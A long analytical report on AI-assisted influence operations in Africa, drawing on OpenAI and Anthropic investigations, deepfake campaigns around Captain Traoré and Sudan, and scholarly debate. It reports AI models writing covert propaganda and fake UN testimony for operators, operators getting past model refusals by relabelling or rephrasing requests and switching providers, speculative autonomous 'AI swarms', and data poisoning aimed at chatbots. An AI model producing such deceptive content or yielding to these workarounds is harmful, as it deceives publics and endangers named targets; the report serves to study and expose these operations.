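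The most ambitious of these projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That is a lot for a Telegram channel but little compared with the more than $1.5 million that Politology spent on influence in the Central African Republic alone between January and October 2024. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals, so Rybar may never have found a buyer. The documents show what Rybar wanted to sell, but we can only guess who might have been interested. OpenAI does not claim that a government ordered any of the projects.

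An Emirati operation had the clearest government customer. Anthropic banned a single user who ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In each session, Claude received a standing document stating that its mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The UAE opposes the Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The document listed senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients, and Anthropic has high confidence in the link to the government, though it does not publish the officials' names.

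Much of the work concerned Sudan, where the UAE has backed the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) against the army. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and paid for the network. The operator also set up a front charity that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports that the state had written, and used the name of a real Sudanese human rights group. Claude wrote complete testimony for two named people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses, and the operator made sure neither speech mentioned the UAE. Other files profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and several journalists, and collected material against UN experts who had criticised the UAE over Sudan.

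The operator's preparation is well documented, but it is unclear whether the speeches took place. In its list of general trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the Council, but in its description of this case it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

Other researchers have found accounts on X with similar politics, without tying them to this operator. Jones's *Nobody Talks Like This* lists 50 that blame Sudan's army and the Muslim Brotherhood for the country's suffering and praise the UAE. He concludes from their odd idioms and shared slogans that they were using generative AI. That is weaker evidence than a company's records, because people working from the same script also repeat each other. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* (2026), a University of South Carolina study, covers three networks totaling over 27,000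 fake accounts, most of which promoted the RSF and views aligned with the UAE's. Only one network stood out for its AI-assisted personas, which mainly replied to real users. The operators apparently could produce large numbers of accounts and posts without a text model, and used one for exchanges that resembled conversation.

### Which jobs the models took over

Almost every campaign used a model to draft text. Only the operators in Bangui are known to have used one to manage staff.

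| Task | Where it appears | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting posts, articles and scripts | All the cases | Chose the subject and the line to take |
| Translating, summarising and writing in foreign languages | Politology's ChatGPT accounts, Fish Food, Rwanda, LKM | Picked the sources and checked whether the result was usable |
| Rewriting one story for different audiences | LKM, the Russian state media accounts | Decided what each audience should hear |
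| Writing in the name of invented or borrowed people | No Bell, LKM, Empowering Ghana, the Emirati operation | Set up the accounts and found outlets or speakers |
| Planning and research | Fish Food, the Emirati operation, Bangui | Set the aims |
| Managing staff | Bangui | Ran the station and had the final say |
| Forging documents | Bangui | Supplied the original design files |

People kept control of the message throughout. The Kenyan operator already had talking points, and the No Bell user had a manager. The reused templates in Bangui suggest that most of the planning happened before anyone prompted the AI. Several operators also asked for text that readers would not recognise as AI-generated.

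In Bangui, the same propaganda job can be roughly compared before and after AI. According to Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*, Ephrem Yalike, a reporter who later fled, began each morning by collecting all press coverage of the Russians and the government, good and bad. He wrote an article denying whatever the critics had said, then took the stories to the newspapers. Each journalist who got one published received 10,000 francs, about €15.

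By 2026 ChatGPT was summarising the press and Claude was writing the stories, so models had taken over two of Yalike's three tasks. People still handled the third, paying journalists. Several people in the Central African media told All Eyes on Wagner that the manager of a tiny outlet inside Radio Lengo Songo's building receives large sums from the Russians and passes money on to other journalists, including at press conferences.

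Some of Politology's other work would be just as hard to automate. In 2024 it ran a campaign against Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for the American charity FHI360, whom it accused of spying. The leaked accounts list 39 articles in African media at a total cost of $22,750, or about $580 each. The campaign also included a round table, a letter from a Central African member of parliament to the US Congress and a motorcycle rally through Bangui called "Death to Spies". A model could have drafted the articles and the letter, but somebody still had to find the editors, the politician and the riders.

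### What models refused, and what operators did next

Figueira's case also shows why it mattered that Claude refused the Bangui operator's request for content naming real individuals as militants, which was meant to get the security forces to act against them. In that setting, a false accusation on the radio can help keep someone in detention. Armed Wagner men had already seized Figueira when Radio Lengo Songo called him an American spy in May 2024. He told All Eyes on Wagner that they beat him and threatened to kill him. A court later sentenced him to ten years, and he came home in April 2026.

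After the refusal, the operator switched to stories that cited anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say what those stories claimed or whether they were broadcast. If they left out the names, the refusal removed the most dangerous part, although the operator could have added names by hand.

Claude raised a milder objection that the scheme for scoring journalists gave weight to their politics. The operator got around this more easily, by giving the political criterion a neutral label, and kept using the scores. Similar things happened outside Africa. A Turkish firm selling an election-manipulation service in Malaysia rephrased its requests after Claude identified one document as political defamation. One user linked to Russian state media told Claude to drop its warnings that certain claims were unverified and present everything as confirmed.

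Most of these operators' requests did not look objectionable. A diplomat or an aid worker might also ask for a summary of the Central African press, and All Eyes on Wagner argues that such simple tasks are very hard for platforms to identify and block. Fifty cheerful posts about electricity prices would suit an ordinary marketing campaign. The requests for Rybar were more obviously suspect, but OpenAI does not report that ChatGPT refused any of them, even the one that discussed inflaming protests in Madagascar. The companies seem to have stopped these campaigns mainly by banning accounts once investigators had worked out who was behind them and what the text was for.

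Bans did not always stop the campaigns. After OpenAI closed the Rwandan accounts, it had to ban new ones that were generating similar comments. An X account that the Clemson researchers had listed was still active later, attacking South Africa's president with AI-made pictures, according to Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified*. In Ghana, OpenAI banned DigitSol's accounts before the election, but Empowering Ghana kept publishing until the day after it.

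Operators can also switch AI providers. Anthropic found the Kenyan account after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, so the operator or someone close to them had probably used ChatGPT first. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

The best evidence of what happens after a model refuses outright to help with a campaign comes from a case with no African target. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag spreading on a small scale across several platforms, with material that its own models did not appear to have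 made.

The same user's reports mentioned open-weight Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which the operators ran on their own equipment. No African case is known to have relied on such a model, but most came to light only because OpenAI or Anthropic reviewed its own users' activity.

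## AI-made video, images and voices

A planted newspaper article reaches only people who can read it, but AI models can now turn the same message into speech, video or song in whatever language people speak at home. Bakary Sambe, director of the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, says in allAfrica's *AI Deepfakes and Fake Fighters Reshape Mali's Information War* (2026) that dubbed voices reach people who were "beyond the reach of written propaganda".

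Synthetic media (images, sound or video that a model has generated or altered) are also harder to trace than text. Someone who finds a clip on TikTok cannot see the prompts used to make it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could see the prompts behind most of the text campaigns. The clip's maker may also have used different companies' models for the script, face and voice.

### A newsreader who does not exist

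OpenAI ran into this difficulty with "Stop News", the Russian operation that had written articles for imitation African news sites. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a second round of activity, a year after the first bans, in which the operators asked ChatGPT for fewer pictures and more video scripts. An operator would paste in a long Russian text, ask for a short script and a French translation, and then ask for a description and hashtags to help people find the clip. The operators appeared to work for a marketing company, since they also wrote advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling sites.

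For the most elaborate clips, the operators split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently to feed into another company's video model. OpenAI could not establish which model, and it does not know what produced the operation's newsreader, an invented person who introduced footage of African events on YouTube and TikTok. A caption in one clip praising Russia's Africa Corps has the French word *ces* ("these") where it needs *ses* ("its"). ChatGPT's translation had the right word, so somebody probably generated the caption from the soundtrack without having a competent French speaker check it.

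Few people watched the videos. The TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers, and its 56 videos averaged 105 likes and got between 87 and 63,300 views. The YouTube channel averaged 5,100 views per video, and OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone re-shared them. OpenAI originally put the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because several British websites seemed to be its partners. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add pages to those sites without the owners' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

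OpenAI does not name a customer for "Stop News", but it relies on VIGINUM's research into the same operation, which VIGINUM traces to African Initiative in Moscow. "Stop News" is therefore one of the better-supported examples of a state-backed video campaign in Africa, though it is also one of the least watched.

### Mali and "Algorithms at War"

On 25 April 2026, JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, attacked in Mali together with the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mainly Tuareg movement that wants independence for the north. They killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, and drove the army and the Africa Corps out of the northern town of Kidal.

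In September, the Timbuktu Institute published *Algorithms at War*, a study of how all the parties to this conflict use generative AI. Sud Quotidien's *In Mali, generative AI joins the information war* summarizes it in detail. To study the jihadists and separatists, the researchers examined particular posters, videos and accounts for the flaws that AI models leave behind. The part on Russia relies heavily on earlier investigations by OpenAI, Meta and VIGINUM, so it contains less new information.

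JNIM used AI least. In June its media arm, Az-Zallaqa, released AI-made posters advertising real videos of the April attacks. In the posters, buildings blended into vegetation and surfaces were unnaturally smooth. The institute worries more about what JNIM could do next, such as dubbing its propaganda into about 15 regional languages or using chatbots to recruit. Islamic State already does some of this, but the institute does not report that JNIM does.

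The separatists' supporters have been more inventive. "Azzghim", a Tuareg fighter whose tirades against the Africa Corps circulate widely on TikTok, is an artificial character. The researchers found distorted pixels, unnatural movements and inconsistent sound in several of his videos. One account with 207,000 followers only reposts and remixes his videos, and another features a teenage boy who also appears to be artificial. These characters give the movement spokesmen who cannot be captured or interrogated. The accounts repost one another, which makes support look broader than it may be. The accounts are unofficial, and it is unclear how far the FLA's leaders control them.

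Sambe describes Russia's use of AI as a move from cottage industry to industrial production. After the defeat at Kidal, he says, deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people or events) and coordinated posts presented the Africa Corps favourably and blamed France and Ukraine for equipping the attackers. DFRLab's *Pro-Russia, pro-Wagner activity surges following Mali and Wagner forces' defeat in battle* (2024) describes 27 YouTube channels that became busier after an earlier defeat, when Tuareg rebels beat Wagner and the Malian army at Tinzaouaten. The channels used what sounded like AI narration over material stolen from local news outlets and Sputnik.

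The institute also describes a "state-level, professionalised and systematic adoption" of the technology by both the Africa Corps and Mali's government. Its most-watched example gives that claim limited support. The TikTok account @6tm_officiel has more than 436,000 followers, and its AI-made video of the recapture of Kidal got 4.7 million views. But an individual in Bamako runs the account, and the published summaries mention no payment or instruction from the state. He may have an official client or simply support the army. The government's role is clearer in its suspension of foreign broadcasters, which left Malians with fewer ways to check what had happened in Kidal.

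### The songs for Captain Traoré

Burkina Faso's leader, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, is the subject of the largest wave of synthetic media yet documented in Africa. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1283* page mentions an earlier pro-Traoré video, from January 2023, that reportedly used presenters from Synthesia, a company that sells AI avatars. *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (DFRLab, August 2024) found another precursor in accounts that had thousands of followers and praised Putin and the Sahel's leaders in French.

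The wave began in spring 2025. In early April, General Michael Langley, then head of US Africa Command, told the US Senate that Burkina Faso's gold was helping to protect its junta. Many Africans took this as a threat to remove Traoré, and hundreds of AI videos praising him followed. In the best-known series, AI-generated versions of Beyoncé, Rihanna, Eminem and the imprisoned singer R. Kelly perform songs called "God Protect Ibrahim Traoré". France 24's *Hundreds of deepfake music videos are celebrating the president of Burkina Faso* (2025) counted at least 294 such videos on 127 YouTube channels, with 8.6 million views in total.

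The fake speeches drew even larger audiences. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* puts the audience for one of them, about cobalt and colonialism, at over 26 million. The magazine also found that the 100 most popular videos from 45 TikTok accounts devoted to Traoré or to Sudan's two warring generals had 144 million views. According to the Lowy Institute's *How Burkina Faso's strongman became Indo-Pacific's unlikely hero*, Traoré posts also appeared in Vanuatu, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands from early April, mostly originating with African community pages and professional content creators.

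### Who makes them

The maker reporters know most about is Oguji Nnamdi Kenneth, a 33-year-old Nigerian. He told the BBC that he made his R. Kelly video because he admires Traoré, and that it earned him $2,000 from YouTube. By then it had 1.8 million views, according to the BBC's *Deepfakes, celebrities, and fake news used to glorify the junta leader* (2025). An unnamed Nigerian, apparently the same man, told France 24 that people began asking for similar videos after his went viral, and that he now charges about $1,000 each. He would not say who his customers were.

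Advertising income can explain why people make cheap videos and hope for a hit, but it is a poor reason to commission an expensive one. Kenneth earned about $1.10 per thousand views. At that rate, all 294 videos together would have made roughly $10,000 at most, shared among 127 channels. A customer who paid $1,000 for a video would need about 900,000 views to recover the money, and fewer than ten of the 294 can have had that many. The customers may have miscalculated, or they may have wanted something other than advertising money.

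Other evidence also points to money as the motive. *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints*, by HumAngle, a Nigerian outlet that covers conflict, traced seven fake speeches to three YouTube channels and found advertisements running in the videos. Two of the channels listed their location as France, though anyone can list a false location. HumAngle concluded that one team ran all three, but it relied largely on AI models comparing the channels' writing styles, which is weak evidence. The content of one channel, Univers Inspirant, is stronger evidence of a profit motive. Only six of its 112 videos did not feature Traoré, and those six praised French leaders past and present. A junta that expelled French troops is unlikely to have paid for them. Similar videos also draw large audiences on subjects in which no African government has an interest. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking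 site, found 24 fake celebrity songs mourning the US activist Charlie Kirk, with 4.6 million views.

The main evidence for state direction is timing. On 27 April 2025 Burkina Faso's state news agency announced that Traoré was "worshipped around the world", citing a post by the Ghanaian rapper Sarkodie that read "God Protect Ibrahim Traoré". Three days later the authorities held a global day of support for him, and most of the music videos appeared in early May. Mathieu Pellerin, a Sahel analyst at the International Crisis Group, told France 24 that the two efforts seemed coordinated. However, the first versions of the song had appeared in March, before Sarkodie's post, so the government could have been following an existing trend, and the video makers could then have followed the government.

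A Burkinabè communications specialist quoted anonymously in AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025) said that some of the people sharing the videos belonged to the junta's propaganda unit, the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions, and that others did it for money. The specialist said a US-based activist, Ibrahima Maiga, leads the unit. PlaneteAfrique's *Désinformation au Burkina* (2026) summarises a Reporters Without Borders investigation which alleges that the defence minister, Célestin Simporé, ordered the fabrication of a rumour. These allegations do not connect the government to a particular AI video.

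Evidence of Russian help mostly concerns distribution. A Facebook page presented as belonging to the Russian television channel Rossiya 1 shared the fake Beyoncé song. Code for Africa found 165 Facebook accounts using identical wording to spread a false claim that Putin had sent special forces to protect Traoré from the Americans. That claim got 10.9 million views in ten days, more than all the music videos France 24 counted. AFP's Burkinabè source ruled out direct Russian involvement in the junta's unit but said Russia amplifies its message. ADF Magazine, which has reason to blame Moscow, says it is unclear who produced the Beyoncé video.

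Many of Traoré's admirers are certainly sincere. Kenneth wanted both to honour him and to earn money. John Mutuma, a Kenyan law student, told New Lines that he shares the clips although he knows some are fictional, because "they speak to a truth I feel inside". Probably no single organisation ran the wave. Fans and small traders seem to have produced much of the material, and Burkina Faso's government and Russian accounts then helped to spread it. Some of the makers may also have had paying clients with political motives, and Kenneth's unnamed customers are the most obvious candidates.

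### A cloned voice in Sudan and a false endorsement

The Traoré songs are seldom convincing, but fake recordings from Sudan's war were much more so. From late August 2023, an anonymous TikTok account posted dozens of what it called leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the deposed president, who was believed to be seriously ill and had not been seen in public for about a year. The clips sounded like calls on a bad telephone line, which hid their faults, and they got hundreds of thousands of views.

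BBC journalists exposed the recordings that October, with help from a listener who had recognised the words of the first one. The recordings matched a Facebook broadcast made days earlier by Al Insirafi, a Sudanese commentator who never shows his face. When the journalists played the two together, the words and pauses lined up. Somebody had apparently put the broadcast through voice-conversion software, which keeps a speaker's timing but replaces the sound of the voice. The match is unusually good proof because it does not depend on a detection tool. It does not identify the account's owner, however, and nobody has shown that either army was behind the account.

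New Lines magazine also found TikTok accounts that used AI to portray the leaders of Sudan's rival forces as national saviours. Fifteen of the accounts it examined were devoted to the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and another 15 to Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who leads the Rapid Support Forces. The magazine did not establish who ran the accounts.

A fake can influence an election even if it is exposed soon after the vote. In March 2024, two months before South Africa's general election, a doctored video showed Donald Trump urging South Africans to vote for uMkhonto weSizwe, the new party of former president Jacob Zuma. Trump had made no such appeal, but Zuma's daughter Duduzile shared the video on X.

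A year later, about five months before Côte d'Ivoire's presidential election of October 2025, social media users spread a false report that soldiers had overthrown President Alassane Ouattara. The West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa mentions the rumour alongside the Traoré videos in *Inside the AI-driven propaganda elevating Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traore*, and believes the videos have fed calls for military takeovers elsewhere. That connection is plausible, since the videos present a coup leader as the solution to bad politicians. But Dubawa does not show that anyone used AI to make the rumour, and a false coup report can spread as a few lines of text.

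### Fakes that admit to being fake

Whoever cloned Bashir's voice wanted people to believe he had spoken, but many makers of Traoré videos admit that theirs are invented. France 24 found that YouTube described the music videos as "altered or synthetic content", and Kenneth told the BBC that people should know his video was artificial. These makers still portray Traoré as a hero, chosen by God and loved by the world's most famous singers.

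Fact-checkers deal with claims, so the second kind tends to escape them. Dubawa could refute the claim that Burkina Faso had paid off its national debt by citing the African Development Bank's forecast that the debt would rise to 65% of GDP. A video of Beyoncé kneeling in prayer is much harder to fact-check, because the only factual question is whether she really did it, and the maker has already said she didn't. Some viewers don't care whether a video is real. One wrote under the cobalt speech, "If this is AI, then let AI lead us." When somebody on LinkedIn pointed out that a Traoré speech was a deepfake, an American pan-Africanist replied, "So what?" Whether such videos change what people believe is a separate question, but a correction is unlikely to change the mind of somebody who already knew the video was fake.

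Openly fictional or AI-made content is often presented as real once people start copying it. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) traced a 25-minute Traoré speech to a YouTube upload whose description called it "entirely fictional content" made for entertainment. The British fact-checkers also found a Facebook copy with 626,000 likes. In another story, a flight attendant asks Traoré to give up his business-class seat to a Frenchman. The original, with 4.5 million views, was labelled as fiction, but other channels retold it as news. Dubawa's *Beyoncé has not endorsed Ibrahim Traoré in her song* found that one fake song came from Ai Starrz, a channel that openly advertises AI music, before TikTok users passed it off as real. Nancy Blaq, a Ghanaian influencer with 2.7 million followers, added a scene in which Beyoncé stopped a concert at Madison Square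 Garden to deliver the message.

A video can therefore carry a disclaimer on one platform and deceive viewers on another, even if nobody edits it. The disclaimers may not be entirely innocent either. The description of the 25-minute speech also called it the "full speech that mainstream media doesn't want you to hear". Including both statements satisfies the platform's rules while still attracting viewers who will believe the video.

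### Real footage that people call fake

As convincing fakes become common, genuine recordings also become easier to dismiss. An early case occurred in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo suffered a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. The government then released a video of his New Year's address, in which he looked stiff and hardly blinked, and some of his opponents called it a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 soldiers seized the national radio station and announced that the address had reinforced doubts about his ability to govern. Their coup failed within hours. Forensic analysts later found no evidence of manipulation in the video, and Bongo appeared in public that August. The stroke probably caused his stiffness.

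Detection software does not reliably settle such arguments. Dubawa ran a video about Traoré's supposed aircraft and smartphone company through a scanner that combines four detection models. The models put the chance that the video was a deepfake at 90%, 38%, 34% and 0%. Dubawa had better grounds for calling the story false, since neither the presidency's website nor any credible news outlet had mentioned such a company. But a politician could run an embarrassing recording through the same four models and publish only the highest score.

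## Three views of what generative AI changes

Researchers agree that the operators of these campaigns now use generative AI, but they disagree about how much it changes. Most lean towards one of three views. The threat view holds that cheap AI content greatly increases the danger of influence operations in Africa. The distribution view holds that operators already had enough content, and that AI does not supply the audiences, trusted outlets and money they lacked. The domestic view holds that African governments, local grievances and weak media matter more than foreign actors or AI.

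### The threat view

Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) make a general argument about AI propaganda in *Slopaganda*, their word for unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They think it differs from older propaganda in its volume, its speed and how closely it can fit its audience. A newspaper looks the same to every reader, but a model can write a different version for each group or even each person. Refuting a false claim also takes far more work than making it up.

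A large volume of messages may itself persuade people. In experiments, people tend to rate a statement as truer after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Klincewicz and colleagues think the panic over Cambridge Analytica, the firm accused of micro-targeting American voters in 2016, was unjustified but anticipated something that AI now makes possible. They also think even small effects are dangerous when elections are close. They acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how repetition interacts with other influences on opinion.

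Conditions in Africa could make the same content more damaging. Schroeder and colleagues noted in October 2026 that pressure on fact-checkers in Ethiopia and Mali can push them away from sensitive political claims, and that platforms have rarely made Africa a priority when moderating. Models still perform worse in most African languages than in English, but this may offer little protection, because the same shortage of data also weakens automatic moderation and fact-checking in those languages. Operators can get round the problem by writing in French, using video or hiring a local speaker, while moderators have to deal with whatever language a rumour arrives in.

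A campaign can also do harm without convincing anyone. It can bury an awkward story under other subjects, tire people out until they stop trying to work out what is true, or drive a journalist or activist out of public life with abuse that looks spontaneous.

### AI swarms

The newest part of the threat view is about models that run accounts as well as write for them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and act on their own. Its 22 authors include the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

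In their 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm more tightly, as a coordinated set of agents that keep partly stable identities or roles, act on shared information, adjust to feedback and together pursue an influence goal with some autonomy. The definition has five properties, which a system can have to varying degrees. There must be several agents or personas (multiplicity), and their actions must serve one campaign even if the posts look unrelated (coordination). The agents must keep an identity, a memory or a role over time (persistence) and change what they do when users, platforms or events change (adaptation). The system must also be able to divide up tasks and revise its tactics with less human direction than an ordinary campaign needs (collective agency).

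A swarm changes what its accounts post according to how people react, without anyone ordering the change. Accounts that repost messages from a central list on a timetable are not a swarm, even if there are a thousand of them, and neither are fifty accounts that one person runs with a chatbot. If a newspaper in Bamako debunked a false story, simple automated accounts would go on posting it. A swarm would detect that the story had stopped getting replies and drop it from the accounts that talk to students. It might keep the story going among soldiers' families and have other accounts attack the newspaper's owner.

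Schroeder and colleagues place such systems at the top of a ladder with four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content production | Writes, translates, summarises or varies messages | Run the campaign |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Keeps up several accounts with distinct identities | Direct most of what the accounts do |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets, coordinates accounts | Supervise less closely |
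| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Little, once the campaign is running |

The paper calls the fourth level speculative. It reports "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale and describes such swarms as mainly experimental. Most of the documented African campaigns belong on the first level. LKM's invented newsrooms, with their matching X accounts, are closer to the second.

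This lack of evidence is hard to interpret. Investigators usually find networks by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, and a good swarm would vary its wording and timing, so one could be running unnoticed. But the same reasoning would explain any number of failed searches, which makes the claim difficult to test. To address this, Schroeder and colleagues propose signs to look for, such as accounts that divide up their work differently after a platform bans some of them.

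In the meantime they expect mixed operations, in which people contribute judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts, and use models to translate and to produce content in volume. In conflict-affected African states, they think the most immediate risk may come from domestic governments and their challengers, which brings the leading statement of the threat view in Africa close to the domestic view on this point.

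### The distribution view

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to fears, raised in the year after ChatGPT's release, that AI would produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader.

They argued that more false material should change little, because demand limits how much of it people read, and AI does not give anyone more time to read. The internet already holds a vast amount of false material that nobody reads. The average user sees very little of it, and a small group of very active people who seek it out account for most of the consumption.

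They thought better fakes would have the same problem, since most people get their news from a few familiar outlets and would never see the fakes. They added that AI also helps honest journalists. Because reliable content is so much more common, they calculated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. A model can tailor a message to one person but does not control the system that delivers it, so they saw the cost of reaching people, rather than the cost of writing to them, as the bottleneck.

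Parts of the essay are out of date. It argued that models were unlikely to personalise much, because the models of 2023 held no direct information about their users. A footnote set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots might befriend large numbers of strangers and then misinform them. Schroeder and colleagues now fear something close to this. Anthropic has since reported an operator who cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. That operator already had a list of contacts, whereas someone trying to befriend a million strangers would still have to get them to reply.

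Two of the three authors returned to the subject after the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that the predicted disasters did not happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered more than AI did. It puts more weight than their earlier work on how hard mass persuasion is with any tool. Voters already have loyalties, interests and experience, and new information usually shifts their views only a little, if at all. In one American experiment the paper cites, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

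Anthropic's investigators found that most of the content they uncovered drew little or no real engagement, and OpenAI's investigators reached a similar judgement about the Russian "Stop News" videos. In Anthropic's findings, content had the widest real reach when state media distributed it through FM, satellite and shortwave radio and global television.

Anthropic's figures are low partly because it banned some operators before they could build a following. Its investigators are also closer to the threat view on how AI helps operators behind the scenes. They found operators using models to write doctrine manuals, target databases and staff contracts, work that would otherwise need "a staffed program office". Some operators kept their instructions in files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. With one such central set-up, the people producing the content never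 needed to know each other.

### The domestic view

Herman Wasserman, a journalism professor at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, says that Africa's disinformation problem began well before the American election of 2016, and he objects to a history that starts with Russia and Donald Trump. African political parties, for example, hire trolls and digital targeting firms to try to sway elections. His article was published by IDRC, the Canadian development agency that funds his project on disinformation.

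Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and Ahmed (2024), in *The geopolitics of disinformation*, tested whether people who follow Russian and Chinese media are more likely to believe what Moscow and Beijing want them to. In November and December 2022 they surveyed 4,613 people online in Angola, Ethiopia, South Africa and Zambia. Respondents judged two statements that suited Russia, including that NATO's expansion had caused the war in Ukraine, and two that suited China, including that the United States would be to blame for any war over Taiwan.

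The researchers found no consistent link between following Russian or Chinese outlets and believing the statements. People's opinions of the great powers predicted their beliefs much better. Those with a favourable view of the United States were less likely to believe any of the four statements. Those with a favourable view of China were more likely to believe both of the Chinese-favoured statements, and those with a favourable view of Russia were more likely to believe the one about NATO. The researchers suggest that such agreement may be a response to decades of American intervention in Africa and elsewhere rather than a sign that influence operations work. They would like Western governments to reflect on their own conduct as well as criticising others.

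The survey cannot rule out successful propaganda. The researchers asked about named outlets such as RT, Sputnik and CGTN, so somebody who had read a planted article in a Zambian newspaper would not have counted as exposed to Russian material. Earlier propaganda may also have helped form the opinions that the researchers treat as the cause. Respondents were younger, more urban and better educated than their countries' populations. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two-thirds of the way through the fieldwork, so the results provide no evidence about AI.

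Other research supports parts of the argument. *Disinformation Without Deception*, a Shorenstein Center talk about research in Côte d'Ivoire and Mali, argued that Russian messages work by resonating with existing grievances, sometimes even when people recognise the content as misleading. This fits the admirers of Captain Traoré who share videos they know to be fake. *Africa's democracies must guard against local online influencer networks*, from the Institute for Security Studies, described local networks and apparently limited overt foreign influence in South Africa's election, though the research had not set out to look for foreign campaigns. One prominent influencer claimed that Russian agents had paid him up to 50 rand (about $2.70) for each post he liked, but nobody has been able to verify this.

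The domestic view also includes two political objections to talk of foreign manipulation. One is that it condescends to Africans by treating them as passive victims instead of people with reasons for what they think. Elites certainly make their own calculations. Even ECFR, whose policy brief urges Europeans to push back against Russia, says that most African governments and elites are "skilfully hedging their bets" between Europe and Russia. Ordinary users are harder to generalise about. In interviews by Madrid-Morales and co-authors in Kenya and Senegal, some social media users believed they could do a great deal about misinformation, but not all of them acted on that belief, and they rarely looked for fact-checks.

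The other objection is that the fight against disinformation gives governments an excuse to censor. Uganda's regulator cited misinformation when it ordered the internet shutdown of January 2026. Russia's Politology network lobbied four African governments for laws against "foreign agents".

### How they answer one another

People who hold the threat view reply that the distribution view's evidence comes from campaigns run by human staff. The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation reached a tiny audience, with 1% of users seeing 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues (2025) accept that result as an example of the limits on cost, pace and experimentation that human staff face and that AI can help overcome.

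They add that some propaganda may not need human readers. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them and chatbots will repeat their claims. This would avoid the bottleneck that Simon and his co-authors describe, but nobody has shown how often chatbots repeat these claims to Africans.

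Part of their reply to the domestic view comes from Africans. In a Botswana newspaper, Muzengeza (2026) argues that leaked files on a foreign influence network in 34 African countries disprove the idea that the gravest threats to African democracy are internal. Mark Duerksen and Jason Warner, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, say that African governments, fact-checkers and civil society groups have raised the most urgent alarms, so taking the threat seriously hardly ignores African opinion. They worry that scepticism inadvertently helps Moscow deny what it does. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Domestic Disinformation on the Rise in Africa* traces even home-grown campaigns to tactics that Russia and Saudi Arabia used first on the continent.

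Warner works for a US Army research office, so he, like the Africa Center, has an institutional interest in foreign rivals. Muzengeza has no such interest. However, a network's presence in 34 countries shows how hard a foreign power is trying, but doesn't establish that its influence matters more than rigged elections or the jailing of editors.

People who hold the distribution view can answer *Slopaganda*'s argument about repetition. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites experiments in which the illusory truth effect disappears when people distrust the source or think poorly of the information around them, so readers may start to discount everything in a feed that fills up with AI posts. *Don't Panic (Yet)* also suggests that alarm spreads easily because people believe others are more gullible than they are.

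The distribution view conflicts less with the domestic view, because both start from what audiences want. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that conspiracy theories are equally available everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. They would add that a message still has to reach the people who hold a grievance. Politology still had to pay newspapers and a radio station in countries where anti-French feeling was already strong.

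Against the threat view, people who hold the domestic view question whether agreement with a Russian claim shows that propaganda worked. The American Security Project, a Washington think-tank, cites a survey of four African countries in which more than 70% of respondents thought NATO's expansion was the main factor behind the war in Ukraine, and presents this as evidence of the Kremlin's success. The survey appears to be the one by Madrid-Morales and colleagues, who drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Belief in the NATO claim is a weak test of propaganda's effect because people with little exposure to Russian media hold it too.

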